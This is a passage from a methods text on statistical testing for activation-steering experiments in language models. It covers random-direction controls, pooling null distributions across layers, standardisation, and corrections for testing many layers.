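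Luo and colleagues' effects were not quite normally distributed, even for isotropic additions. If they were normal, their average of 1.12 and 95th percentile of 2.35 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.75, and the largest of 320 draws would typically be about 3.3. The largest observed effect was 2.78. The upper tail was therefore shorter than a normal distribution's, and a p-value calculated from a normal curve would have been too large that far above the average. Effects from label-shuffled controls also depart from normality, but differently, because many of them cluster just below the target's effect.

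Extrapolation is the larger risk. Under the same normal fit, only about one isotropic direction in 65,000 would have an effect larger than the target's 4.23. That may be true, but 320 draws are too few to confirm it.

Methods from extreme-value theory fit a curve only to the largest control effects. The researcher picks a high cut-off a, counts the n controls above it, and estimates the probability of an effect larger than x as

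(n/K) × [1 + ξ(x − a)/β]^(−1/ξ),

where the fit determines β, the scale of the tail, and ξ, which governs how quickly it thins out. This drops the assumption that the whole distribution is normal. It still requires independent controls from one continuous distribution, a cut-off far enough into the tail, and a tail that continues in the same way beyond the largest control. It also needs data. The top tenth of 320 controls is 32 values, but the top tenth of 20 is only two. When ξ is negative, the fitted curve ends at a finite value and gives a probability of zero beyond it, the very result that the added ones were meant to prevent. A fitted value can accompany the p-value from ranking, but it should not replace it.

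### More prompts do not replace more directions

Many studies compare the target direction with one random direction on hundreds of prompts and report a very small p-value. Because the unit of replication is the prompt, this p-value shows only that the two directions have different effects, which would usually be true of two random directions as well.

Suppose the effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and there are enough prompts to measure the difference between two directions with a standard error of 1 point. A test across prompts would then find a significant difference between the two directions in 65% of random pairs. Four times as many prompts would halve the standard error and raise this share to 82%.

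Jung and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind when they steered OLMo-3.1-32B. Their target direction came from a probe that predicted whether the next event would change a relationship between characters. They generated 100 stories with the direction added, 100 with it subtracted, 100 with one random direction of the same length at right angles to it, and 100 without steering. The share of such social events changed as follows, in percentage points, at their two highest strengths:

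| Intervention | Second-highest strength | Highest strength |
|---|---|---|
| Target direction added | +17.1 | +26.1 |
| Target direction subtracted | −24.4 | −32.7 |
| Random direction added | −6.6 | −7.8 |

The random direction itself had an effect compared with no steering (p = 0.007 and 0.004 across stories). Incoherent text is unlikely to be the cause, since the random direction produced no degenerate stories in a pilot with 30 stories per condition.

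The target direction differed from the random one at both strengths, with p below 0.001. Jung and colleagues calculated these p-values by randomly flipping the signs of the differences between matched stories, so they reflect variation between stories. If directions are the unit instead, there is only one control, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. Even a t-test that assumes random effects are normal and centred on zero would give a p-value of 0.23 for the increase of 17.1 points, because one control gives very little information about their spread.

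Having only one control also makes it hard to correct for general disturbance. At the second-highest strength, adding the target direction had an effect of +23.7 points relative to the random direction, and subtracting it had an effect of −17.8, so subtraction seems to be the weaker intervention. But the opposite random direction was just as likely to be drawn. If its effect had been +6.6, the figures would have been +10.5 and −31.0, and subtraction would have seemed stronger. If it had also lowered the share of social events, the cause would more likely be a general disturbance that any direction produces. Testing only one sign of one random direction cannot distinguish these cases, and Jung and colleagues describe it as a limited control.

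Three random draws already reveal how much directions can differ. Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, introduced a way to add three directions to a model at once. For each direction, Deng identified words that it made more likely, then counted the prompts, out of 50, on which the probability of those words rose. The controls used random vectors from three seeds:

| Word group | Target directions | Seed 42 | Seed 137 | Seed 2024 |
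|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 44 | 35 | 38 | 5 |
| Localised sacrifice | 44 | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Procedural justice | 40 | 9 | 26 | 30 |
| Empathy | 29 | 24 | 21 | 32 |
| Accountability | 39 | 25 | 24 | 27 |
| Minimalism | 35 | 22 | 22 | 38 |
| All six (of 300) | 231 | 132 | 150 | 152 |

The random results range from 5 to 38 prompts, or 10% to 76%. If each prompt were an independent coin toss, a count of 17 or fewer, or 33 or more, would be significant at 0.05. Six of the 18 random results are that extreme, whereas coin tosses would produce fewer than one on average. A random direction tends to push many prompts the same way, so 50 prompts are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about random directions.

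For the minimalism words, the target raised the probability on 35 of 50 prompts, and Deng reports a p-value of 0.003 for this. But one of the three random-seed controls raised it on 38. The target beat all three of its controls in four of the six word groups, though with only three controls, the p-value for each of those comparisons can't be lower than 0.25.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the general point that an explanation's uncertainty includes more than the variability from a finite sample of inputs. For a claim that v is unusual among directions, the variation across directions matters most, and a confidence interval over prompts leaves it out.

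More prompts still help because they make the measurement of each direction's effect less noisy. Suppose again that the true effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that measuring each effect on 100 prompts adds independent noise of 5 points. The controls' measured effects then have a standard deviation of 5.8 points. With 400 prompts it falls to 3.9, and with 1,600 to 3.3. It can't fall below 3, so beyond a few hundred prompts, compute is better used to run more controls. In a later experiment, Luo and colleagues used 512 test items and 999 controls per family. They point out that the additional controls made the p-values finer but did not add to the statistical power that the test items provide.

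When the target and controls are tested on the same prompts, the p-value from ranking applies only to those prompts. The researcher can repeat the test on held-out prompts to find out whether the target's rank would hold on others. Resampling the existing prompts and recomputing the rank each time takes less work and gives some idea of how stable the rank is.

### When a few controls are enough

A few controls can be enough to estimate the average control effect. If control effects have standard deviation σ, the average of K controls has a standard error of σ/√K, which is 0.45σ for five controls and 0.32σ for ten. Estimating a high percentile with the same precision takes more controls. If the effects are normally distributed, the 95th percentile takes about 4.5 times as many as the average does, the 99th about 14 times as many, and the 99.9th about 88 times as many.

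Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, used five controls in this way. They steered four models that were judging whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. From the target's effect they subtracted the effect of each of five Gaussian vectors of the same length, then divided by the standard deviation across test items. The results hardly depended on which random vector they used:

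| How the model gave its answer | Average over five controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 | 4.84 to 5.06 |
| Letters A and C exchanged | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
| The labels themselves | 5.49 | 5.23 to 5.70 |
| Made-up code words | 4.71 | 4.46 to 4.87 |

Five controls are plenty to show that steering with the original letters moved the answers much further on average than random vectors did. In the second row, where two letters changed meaning, they are enough to show that this average advantage nearly vanished, but not whether it was positive or negative. Random controls with only the original letters could not have shown that the advantage depends on the answer format.

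Each figure averages over twelve combinations of model and label pair, so the narrow ranges do not mean that single random directions have nearly identical effects. If the random vectors acted independently in each combination, their effects within one combination would vary about three and a half times as much as the averages do. The value 4.94 is in units of the variation between test items, so it is not a distance from the null distribution. Gao and colleagues computed the confidence intervals for their main results by resampling test items, so those intervals do not reflect the choice of random directions.

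Averaging has a similar effect in Deng's data. The results for the three random seeds vary widely within single word groups, but over all six groups they are 44%, 50% and 51%, compared with 77% for the target directions. This is fair evidence that the target directions did more than random ones do on average, but three seeds are too few to estimate well how often a random set would reach 77%.

Five to ten controls are usually enough to estimate and subtract the effect of general disturbance, provided the study reports their spread as well as their average. A claim that the target ranks among the top 5% of directions requires at least 19 controls, and preferably a few hundred.

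## Pooling control effects across layers

A researcher who tests a direction v at each of 32 layers, with ten controls per layer, has run 320 control interventions. Ranking v's effect at a layer against only the ten controls at that layer (a within-layer null) cannot give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.091. Pooling all 320 control effects into one null lowers this limit to 1/321, or 0.003, without running the model again. But the pooled p-value can be badly wrong if random directions have larger effects at some layers than at others.

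### How a pooled null works

1. Measure the effect of v at the layer being tested.
2. Collect the effects of all K controls at all L layers.
3. Count the control effects, from any layer, that are at least as large as v's, and call this number b.
4. Compute p = (b + 1)/(KL + 1).

This is the usual Monte Carlo formula with KL controls in place of K. It assumes that control effects have the same distribution at every layer. If v were an ordinary direction, its effect at layer 20 would be exchangeable with those of the layer-20 controls, because the researcher treated them identically. It would be exchangeable with control effects from layer 5 only if the choice of layer made no difference.

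Control effects are likely to differ between layers. A vector of fixed length is usually a larger disturbance at an early layer, and it also passes through more computation, which may amplify or repair it. Raj's comparison of seven depths showed that scaling the vector to the length of the activations does not remove the problem.

### Quiet layers and fragile layers

Suppose an intervention lowers a score, measured in percentage points, and only drops count as evidence. At 28 quiet layers, the effects of random directions have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. At the other four layers, which are fragile, the standard deviation is 4 points. At each layer, the effects are normally distributed around zero. A pool with ten controls per layer contains 280 effects from quiet layers and 40 from fragile ones.

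At a fragile layer, a drop of 4 points is one standard deviation, and 16% of random directions cause a drop at least that large. About six of the 40 fragile controls should therefore reach 4 points, but none of the 280 quiet controls will. At a quiet layer, a drop of 1.5 points is three standard deviations, which only about one random direction in 740 reaches. But 14 of the fragile controls should reach 1.5 points, because that is a small effect at their layers.

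| Result being tested | Matching controls expected from quiet layers | Matching controls expected from fragile layers | Pooled p | Correct p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-point drop at a fragile layer | 0 | 6.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 1.5-point drop at a quiet layer | 0.4 | 14.2 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Pooling control effects across layers makes an ordinary result at a fragile layer look significant and a rare result at a quiet layer look borderline. More controls per layer would not fix this, because one-eighth of the pool would still come from fragile layers.

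The pooled test has the right false positive rate on average across layers. In this example, a drop of about 1.3 points gives p = 0.05. An ordinary direction causes a larger drop 37% of the time at a fragile layer and 0.4% of the time at a quiet one, which averages to 5% over the 32 layers. Someone who tests an ordinary direction at all 32 layers should expect 1.6 false positives, as with any valid test at this level, but 1.5 of them will come from the four fragile layers. If those layers are next to one another, the result will look like evidence that the behaviour is located there.

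### The precedent in gene-expression research

Statisticians debated the same shortcut for microarray data in the early 2000s. A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, often in only a few samples. With four treated and four untreated samples, there are just 70 ways to assign the labels, so a permutation test on one gene cannot give a one-sided p-value below 1/70. *A gene selection method for GeneChip array data with small sample sizes* describes such p-values as highly discrete. If the study covers 10,000 genes, pooling the shuffled scores across genes gives 700,000 null values instead of 70.

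Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu used scores from all genes together in Significance Analysis of Microarrays (SAM), a method they published in 2001. In 2003, Storey and Tibshirani used a pool of this kind to calculate a p-value for each gene. Neither method pooled raw differences. SAM first divides the difference between the two group averages by a measure of that gene's own variability:

score = (average in group 1 − average in group 2) / (s + s₀).

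Here s is the gene's scatter, and s₀ is a small constant that stops genes with almost no measured variation from getting enormous scores.

Several studies reviewed in *A comprehensive evaluation of SAM, the SAM R-package and a simple modification* (Zhang, 2007) found that, even with this scaling, the shuffled scores of genes that really differed between the groups were too widely spread. Shuffling the labels does not always erase a real difference. Suppose a gene has a value of 10 in all four treated samples and 0 in the four untreated ones. A shuffle that puts three treated samples in one group and one in the other still leaves averages of 7.5 and 2.5. The scatter within each group increases too, but not always enough to compensate. These genes widen the pooled distribution, which makes SAM overestimate the number of false positives.

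The original version of SAM estimated that number from the shuffled scores of only the genes it had declared significant. Zhang found that this gave no meaningful estimate of the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among results declared significant. The later software counted shuffled scores from all genes, which gave better but still unsatisfactory estimates. In simulations, *Estimating the False Discovery Rate Using Mixed Normal Distribution* also found that the shuffled scores were too dispersed. Its own method, which fits a curve instead, erred in the opposite direction.

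One fix is to leave the affected genes out of the pool. *Detecting differentially expressed genes for syndromes* first tests each gene by a conventional method, keeps those with p-values of at least 0.1 as "null-like", and pools only those genes' shuffled scores.

Pooling the effects of label-shuffled control directions across layers has the same weakness. These directions often keep a large component along v, so at a layer where v has a strong effect, many of them will too. Including those effects in the pool makes a real but smaller effect at another layer harder to detect. The gene researchers' fix is hard to apply here, because excluding layers where v has a strong effect would make the null distribution depend on v's own results.

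The two fields also use the test for different purposes. A study of 10,000 genes produces a list of candidates, and researchers often care most about the share of the list that is wrong. A pooled null that is right on average may be good enough for that. An activation study usually makes a claim about v at a particular layer, so a false positive rate of 37% at that layer matters even if the average over all layers is 5%.

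Analysts of gene sets (groups of related genes) also choose between one null distribution shared by all sets and a separate null for each. *Gene set enrichment analysis for non-monotone association and multiple experimental categories* reports that a shared null typically uses 1,000 permutations and separate nulls 10,000. It favors separate nulls when there is enough computing power, because the shared null is not always correct. With only 1,000 permutations, though, the estimated false discovery rate for one set ranged from 0.09 to 0.38 depending on the random seed.

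### Published activation studies rarely pool across layers

It is hard to find published studies that pool the effects of random directions from several layers into one null distribution. Many studies intervene at several layers without pooling. For example, *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) ablates a direction for empathy at every layer at once and compares the result with five random directions ablated in the same way. Each random direction gives one effect, so there are five control effects regardless of the number of layers.

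*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) averages over layers before comparing a learned pair of directions with 100 random pairs. It measures how well each pair separates two groups of examples, without intervening on the model, and averages the result over a fixed window of layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the learned pair scored 0.601, while 95% of the random pairs scored between −0.075 and 0.075, and the p-value was 1/101. Control effects need not be equally large at every layer, because every pair is averaged over the same layers, but the most variable layers can dominate the average. If a researcher averaged independent effects over the 28 quiet and four fragile layers above, the fragile ones would contribute 90% of the variance.

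The closest example to a pooled null involves attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) tested GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on completing a repeated sequence of four words. Huang switched off each head in turn, measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell, and chose the five heads with the largest effects. Their average effect on new examples was 0.412.

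Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and with 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five:

| Controls | Average effect | 5th to 95th percentile | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads from any layer | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 | 0.001 |
| Five heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 | 0.001 |

The conclusion is the same because 0.412 is far outside both ranges, but the null distributions differ. Four of the chosen heads were in the first two layers, where heads evidently tend to matter more for this task. The difference between the averages understates that gap because about 16% of the any-layer sets contain at least one of the chosen heads. Leaving out the five chosen heads lowers the average for the rest of the model to about 0.015, less than a third of the average for other heads in the same layers.

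Layer-matched controls are a form of layer-stratified null, which randomises only within layers. Pandey (2026) used a layer-stratified null in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* to test whether the heads most involved in sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake) are also the ones most involved in judging false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, the top 15 heads for each task had 13 in common. Chance would produce an overlap of about one, given the model's 208 heads.

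That figure assumes that every head is equally likely to rank near the top. Gemma-2-2B has eight heads per layer, so if the top heads for both tasks all lay in the same four layers, chance alone would produce about seven shared heads. Pandey therefore shuffled the heads' labels only within layers, which preserved the number of top heads in each. The shuffled labels did not produce as much overlap as the real ones in any of the eight models tested (p < 0.0001 in each). Pandey also reports an extreme difference between layers in Gemma-3-27B, where the norm of the heads' output to the residual stream was about 100 times as large at the first layer as at other layers.

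When controls are matched by layer, a layer can have too few non-target heads to use as controls. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes ablating up to 512 heads in a 14-billion-parameter model, with as many control heads as target heads in each layer. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were targets, so some heads had to serve as both target and control. Random directions avoid this problem because a researcher can always draw more at the same layer.

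Layers do not always matter this much. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) steered sets of 100 heads in a model that reads images, pushing the heads' attention towards one part of the picture. Scores for random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 when the sets matched the target's layers, and from −0.36 to 0.77 when the heads came from any layer. Among 20 random sets from identical layers, scores could differ by as much as 1.1. Mixing layers made little difference to the spread, but sets of 100 heads average over many layers and would hide differences between individual layers.

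### Why 320 effects may be worth far fewer

The formula (b + 1)/(KL + 1) treats each control effect as a separate draw. A large number of draws can be misleading, as in Huang's layer-matched null. The relevant layers contain only 31 heads besides the chosen five, so all 1,000 control sets recombine the same 31 measurements. Drawing a million sets would lower the smallest possible p-value without adding any information about the model.

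Random directions lose independence when a researcher reuses the same ten at every layer. A vector added at layer 12 is still largely present at layer 13, so its effects at the two layers are likely to be similar. If a direction's effects at any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the average of all KL effects is only as precise as the average of

KL / (1 + (L − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ten directions reused at 32 layers, this gives:

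| Correlation between layers | Independent effects with the same precision |
|---|---|
| 0 | 320 |
| 0.1 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 19 |
| 1 | 10 |

The formula applies to the average. For a tail probability, the relevant correlation is between a direction exceeding the target's effect at one layer and the same direction exceeding it at the other. This correlation is usually smaller, but the loss can still be severe. In the extreme case where each direction has exactly the same effect at every layer, the pool consists of ten numbers, each repeated 32 times. An ordinary target exceeds all ten with probability 1/11, or about 9%, but the pooled p-value is then 1/321, or about 0.003.

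Drawing new directions at each layer removes this source of dependence, but others remain. All the controls use the same prompts. If a few prompts are close to the boundary between refusal and compliance, almost any perturbation may change whether the model refuses them, and they will drive the control effects at every layer. Neighbouring layers also tend to behave alike, so four fragile layers in a row may be one fragile stretch of the model. They are therefore weak evidence of how common fragile layers are.

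It is safest to resample the largest groups whose members share something, which for a reused direction means keeping its 32 effects together. Gao and colleagues followed this principle for their test items. When they resampled groups of items to compute confidence intervals, they kept all the items in each selected group, which preserved the dependence among them. They also used the same five random vectors for all prompts and answer formats within each combination of model and label pair.

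### Pooling over prompts, null families, tasks or models

Researchers also combine results over prompts, but usually by averaging, so that each control contributes one effect to the null distribution. Adding the change on each prompt separately would be a mistake, because changes on single prompts vary much more than averages do. With 100 prompts, ten controls would seem to supply 1,000 null values, and the target's average would be compared with noisy changes on individual prompts.

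Pooling controls from different null families changes the hypothesis being tested. The target that Luo and colleagues tested missed the 0.01 threshold against label-shuffled controls, with a p-value of 5/321, or 0.016. None of the 640 controls from the other two families matched the target. Merging all 960 controls would have lowered the p-value to 5/961, or 0.005, and the target would have passed because the 640 easier controls diluted the evidence from the strictest family. The merged test would have rejected only a hypothesis that nobody had proposed, that v came from an equal mixture of the three families.

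Null distributions can differ as much between models as between the quiet and fragile layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports ablations of random attention heads matched by layer to a target set. Across several random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 0.40 percentage points in OLMo 1B and 3.49 in OLMoE 1B-7B. Pooling the results from both models would make the test too strict for targets in OLMo and too lenient for those in OLMoE.

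Differences in model width can also skew a pooled null. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, random ablations had effects near the chance level of 1/d, where d is the model's width. That level ranged from 0.020% in the widest of the 29 models to 0.195% in the narrowest, so the narrow models would supply most of the largest values if the effects were pooled.

Zhao avoided this problem in permutation tests on five models by shuffling the labels 200 times for each model and keeping each model's results separate. Every p-value was 1/201, or about 0.005, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles. Pooling the results from all five models would have lowered this minimum to 1/1,001, but it would have required assuming that a probe trained on shuffled labels performs equally well in models of different widths.

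Results for several tasks within one model are not independent either. *Geometric Evolution Maps* also compares two rules for choosing the layer at which to ablate a concept. One rule did better in 341 of 493 combinations of model and concept. In some models, the same rule did better for all 17 concepts, so the paper tested the 29 per-model proportions, which gave p = 0.0013. Treating the 493 combinations as independent coin tosses would have given a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵.

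### Checking whether layers are similar enough

Plotting the control effects, with one column per layer and one dot per control, shows whether pooling is reasonable. Layers where the dots are more spread out, or centred on a different value, violate the assumption that control effects have the same distribution in every layer. The plot should leave out the target's effects so that they cannot influence the decision to pool.

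Estimated standard deviations will differ somewhat between layers by chance. With ten controls at each of 32 layers and the same true standard deviation everywhere, the largest estimate will typically be about 2.7 times the smallest. The eightfold difference in the earlier example would be much larger than chance typically produces.

A permutation test makes the comparison formal. The researcher subtracts each layer's median from its control effects, shuffles the centered effects among the layers many times, and records the ratio of the largest standard deviation to the smallest after each shuffle. The ratio from the unshuffled data should not be unusual among these values. The Brown–Forsythe test, a standard alternative, compares the average distance from the median across layers. The researcher also needs to compare the layer averages separately, since random directions can shift the score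 systematically at some layers.

Pooling can be unsafe even when a test finds no significant difference in variance between layers. If one layer has twice the standard deviation of the other 31, the Brown–Forsythe test with ten controls per layer has roughly an even chance of detecting it, yet the pooled test would have a false positive rate of about 20% at that layer instead of 5%. The range of differences consistent with the data is therefore more informative than whether the test was significant.

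### Repairing the pool

Researchers can reduce the differences at their source by matching the change in output, measured on neutral prompts, separately at each layer. This makes the overall disturbance the same at every layer. The same disturbance may still affect behaviour differently from layer to layer, so the check remains necessary.

**Standardising.** The usual statistical repair is to put every effect on its own layer's scale before pooling. With m and s the average and standard deviation of the controls at a layer, each effect x becomes

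z = (x − m)/s.

If s were exact, this would solve the problem of the quiet and fragile layers. The 4-point drop would have z = 1 and the 1.5-point drop z = 3, with the correct p-values of 0.16 and 0.001. With ten controls per layer, however, s is only a rough estimate, and the error affects the target and controls differently. Each control helps to determine the m and s used to standardise it, so an unusually large control raises both. With K controls, no control can have a z above (K − 1)/√K, which is 2.85 for ten controls, while the target's z has no upper limit.

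If the effects are normally distributed, an ordinary target will exceed all 320 standardised controls about 3% of the time, but its p-value will then be 0.003. At a threshold of 0.05, its false positive rate will be about 8.5%. With three controls per layer, no control can exceed z = 1.15, but an ordinary target exceeds that value 21% of the time. Adding layers would make the reported p-value smaller without correcting this mismatch.

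A fairer method standardises each control using the mean and standard deviation of the other K − 1 controls at its layer. This removes the limit and makes the test slightly conservative when effects are normally distributed, but it also lowers power. The largest of 320 standardised controls will typically be about 4, compared with 2.9 if the true standard deviations were known, so the target needs a larger effect to reach the smallest p-value.

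*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) shows how large standardised effects can become with few controls. In three models, ablating a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion lowered sentiment-recognition accuracy by 5 to 37 percentage points, while none of the three random directions lowered it by more than 0.88 points. The paper reports that the target's effect was at least 12 standard deviations above the controls in every case, and 196 in Qwen3-8B. With three controls, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. Even if the effects are normally distributed, 12 estimated standard deviations correspond to a one-sided p-value of about 0.005, and a rank-based test gives 1/4. The raw difference between 5 and 0.88 points is more persuasive than the standardised figures.

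Sometimes the standard deviation is zero. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, eight of the 472 comparisons had infinite z-scores because all ten random ablations had the same measured effect. SAM's constant s₀ prevents infinite z-scores, and *Comparative evaluation of gene-set analysis methods* explains that it reduces the significance of genes with very little variation. When applied to layers, s₀ partly restores the original difference between them. With s₀ = 0.5 points, typical control effects after scaling would be 0.5 at the quiet layers and 0.89 at the fragile ones, a ratio of 1.8 compared with 8 before scaling.

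If researchers pooled the 28 quiet layers and the four fragile layers separately, the smallest possible p-values would be 1/281 and 1/41. The 4-point drop would then have a p-value of about 0.18, close to the correct 0.16. In practice, nobody knows in advance which layers are fragile, so researchers can group layers by a rule fixed beforehand, such as depth, or use a separate batch of controls to form the groups. Grouping by depth can fail if a single layer differs sharply from its neighbours. Choosing the groups after seeing the target's effects would let a researcher place a promising layer among the quiet ones.

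**Modelling the variances jointly.** Another option is to estimate each layer's variance partly from its own controls and partly from the other layers:

s̃² = (ν₀s₀² + νs²)/(ν₀ + ν).

Here s₀ is a typical standard deviation across layers (not SAM's constant), ν = K − 1, and ν₀ sets how strongly the estimates move towards the typical value. This gives more stable estimates, but it assumes that the layers' variances cluster around a common value, so it works least well for the fragile layers that caused the problem. In the example, with s₀ = 0.5 and ν₀ = ν = 9, a fragile layer's estimate falls from 4 points to 2.85, and the p-value of a 4-point drop is then about 0.09 instead of 0.16.

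**Keeping the layers separate.** A within-layer null with more draws requires none of these assumptions. Nineteen controls at each of 32 layers, enough for a p-value of 0.05 at any one of them, take 608 runs. Matching the pooled limit of 1/321 at every layer would take 10,240. Testing fewer layers is often a better use of the same compute:

| Use of 320 control runs | Controls per layer | Smallest p at one layer | Layers must be alike |
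|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, pooled | 10 | 0.003 | Yes |
| 32 layers, separate | 10 | 0.091 | No |
| 8 layers, separate | 40 | 0.024 | No |
| 1 layer, separate | 320 | 0.003 | No |

A researcher can choose the layers using different prompts from those in the final test, or by a rule fixed in advance. Jiang ran 500 controls at the layer of each ablation, which allowed p-values as small as 0.002, and all the p-values remained at or below 0.02 after correction for eight tests. Those models were small enough that 500 draws took little compute. In a large model, using all 320 runs at one well-chosen layer gives the same nominal minimum p-value as pooling across layers, and the resulting p-value can be interpreted in the usual way.

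## Testing many layers and reporting the best one

Researchers rarely know in advance at which layer a direction will matter, so many run a layer sweep, testing the direction at each layer in turn. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, ran one on Qwen2.5 7B to test whether the model's representation of moral goodness distorts its estimates of what objects are worth. They intervened at one layer at a time, reversing the activations' component along a moral direction by subtracting it twice. The correlation between the model's ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 without the intervention to 0.55 at the peak of the sweep. To judge such a peak, a researcher needs to know how high the peak would be for an ordinary direction.

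Suppose a researcher tests an ordinary direction at 32 layers, each time with a valid test at a threshold of 0.05. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 0.81. Correlation between layers usually lowers this probability because false positives then tend to occur together, but the expected number of false positives stays at 1.6.

The best layer's effect also overstates what v does. If effects are independent and normally distributed across layers, the largest of 32 is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 80 is 2.4 above it. Deeper models therefore tend to have a larger maximum effect even if nothing else differs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the same problem in comparisons between two models' activations, where researchers often score every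 pair of layers and report the best pair. Earlier work found that larger models converge on similar representations. After Gröger and colleagues corrected for depth and width, this convergence largely disappeared for measures of overall similarity but remained for measures of which examples lie closest together.

### Correcting the p-values from separate layers

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 32 layers and a threshold of 0.05, a layer's result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 32 × 0.05/32 = 0.05, whatever the correlation between layers.

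Bonferroni's correction requires many control runs when the controls are random directions. Reaching a p-value of 0.0016 takes at least 639 controls at each layer, or 20,448 runs in all. Even the earlier pool of 320 control effects is too small, because the lowest p-value it can produce is 0.0031.

Holm's procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The layers before that point pass. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher uses the same order but compares the k-th smallest p-value with kα/m. The researcher then finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and the k layers with the smallest p-values pass.

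Suppose a researcher tests every fourth layer of a 32-layer model, with 999 controls at each of the eight layers. The table shows each layer's threshold and whether it passes:

| Layer | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.002 | 0.0063, pass | 0.0063, pass | 0.0063, pass |
| 20 | 0.007 | 0.0063, fail | 0.0071, pass | 0.0125, pass |
| 12 | 0.020 | 0.0063, fail | 0.0083, fail | 0.0188, pass |
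| 24 | 0.024 | 0.0063, fail | 0.0100, fail | 0.0250, pass |
| 28 | 0.040 | 0.0063, fail | 0.0125, fail | 0.0313, fail |
| 8 | 0.180 | 0.0063, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.0375, fail |
| 32 | 0.440 | 0.0063, fail | 0.0250, fail | 0.0438, fail |
| 4 | 0.710 | 0.0063, fail | 0.0500, fail | 0.0500, fail |

Without correction, five layers would pass. Layer 12's p-value is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but it still passes because layer 24 meets its threshold and the procedure also passes every layer with a smaller p-value.

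Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never passes fewer layers. Suppose v has no real effect at m₀ of the m layers. When the first of these m₀ layers passes, at most m − m₀ others have already passed, so the threshold at that step is at most α/m₀. A false positive therefore requires at least one of the m₀ layers to have a p-value of at most α/m₀, which happens with probability at most α. The guarantee holds however the tests are correlated, as *CMB Data Analysis in the example of the POLARBEAR experiment* (2026) notes when choosing this method for its checks on telescope data.

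The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which at 5% allows an average of about one false positive among twenty reported layers. This is suitable when searching for layers to study further, but a claim that v matters at layer 16 needs control of the family-wise error rate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for tests with some kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, holds under any dependence between tests. For m tests, it divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is 2.7 for eight layers and 4.1 for 32. In the example, only layer 16 would pass. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) uses Benjamini–Yekutieli to test 6,320 possible connections among 80 neurons.

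In practice, Holm and Bonferroni often agree. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which looks for bias in language models' answers about different groups of people, compares the methods on datasets with planted effects. Holm flagged almost the same effects as Bonferroni, while Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects but with much lower precision. But in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), the choice between Holm and Bonferroni changed which rule the study selected. One candidate rule passed Holm's correction after six others had passed, but it failed Bonferroni's.

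Holm's procedure does not reduce the number of controls needed, since the smallest p-value still has to reach 0.05/32. Benjamini–Hochberg can require fewer controls if many layers have small p-values. If v beats every control at 16 of the 32 layers, those layers need a p-value of only 0.025, so 39 controls per layer are enough.

### Ranking whole sweeps by their largest effect

The maximum-statistic test needs far fewer control runs because it treats a whole sweep as a single measurement:

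1. Fix the layers, the strength at each layer, the prompts and the score.
2. Run the target through the whole sweep, then run each of the K controls through the same sweep.
3. At each layer, compute the average m and the standard deviation s of all K + 1 effects, including the target's, and convert each effect x to z = (x − m)/s.
4. For each sweep, keep only the largest z. If a change in either direction counts, keep the largest absolute value.
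5. Count the controls whose largest z is at least as large as the target's, and call this number b. The p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).

If v is no different from the control directions, its maximum across layers is exchangeable with the K controls' maxima and ranks first with probability 1/(K + 1). With 19 control sweeps over 32 layers, this probability is 1/20, so the test can reach 0.05 after 19 × 32 = 608 control runs. Uncorrected tests at the separate layers need the same number of runs, so ranking the maxima corrects for the search over layers without requiring more.

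*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain imaging, explains why setting the threshold from the maximum statistic controls the family-wise error rate. At least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest of the null statistics crosses the threshold, so if the maximum rarely crosses it, false positives are rare across all the layers together. The researcher can also get a corrected p-value for each layer by ranking the target's z at that layer against the controls' maxima.

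Searching across layers still means that v must have a larger effect to pass the test. If layers are independent and effects are normally distributed, v's effect at its best layer typically has to be about 3.6 of the controls' standard deviations above their average to beat all 19 sweeps. At a single layer fixed in advance, it has to be about 1.8 standard deviations above the average to beat 19 controls. With 99 sweeps, v can rank as low as fifth and still pass, so about 3.0 standard deviations is usually enough.

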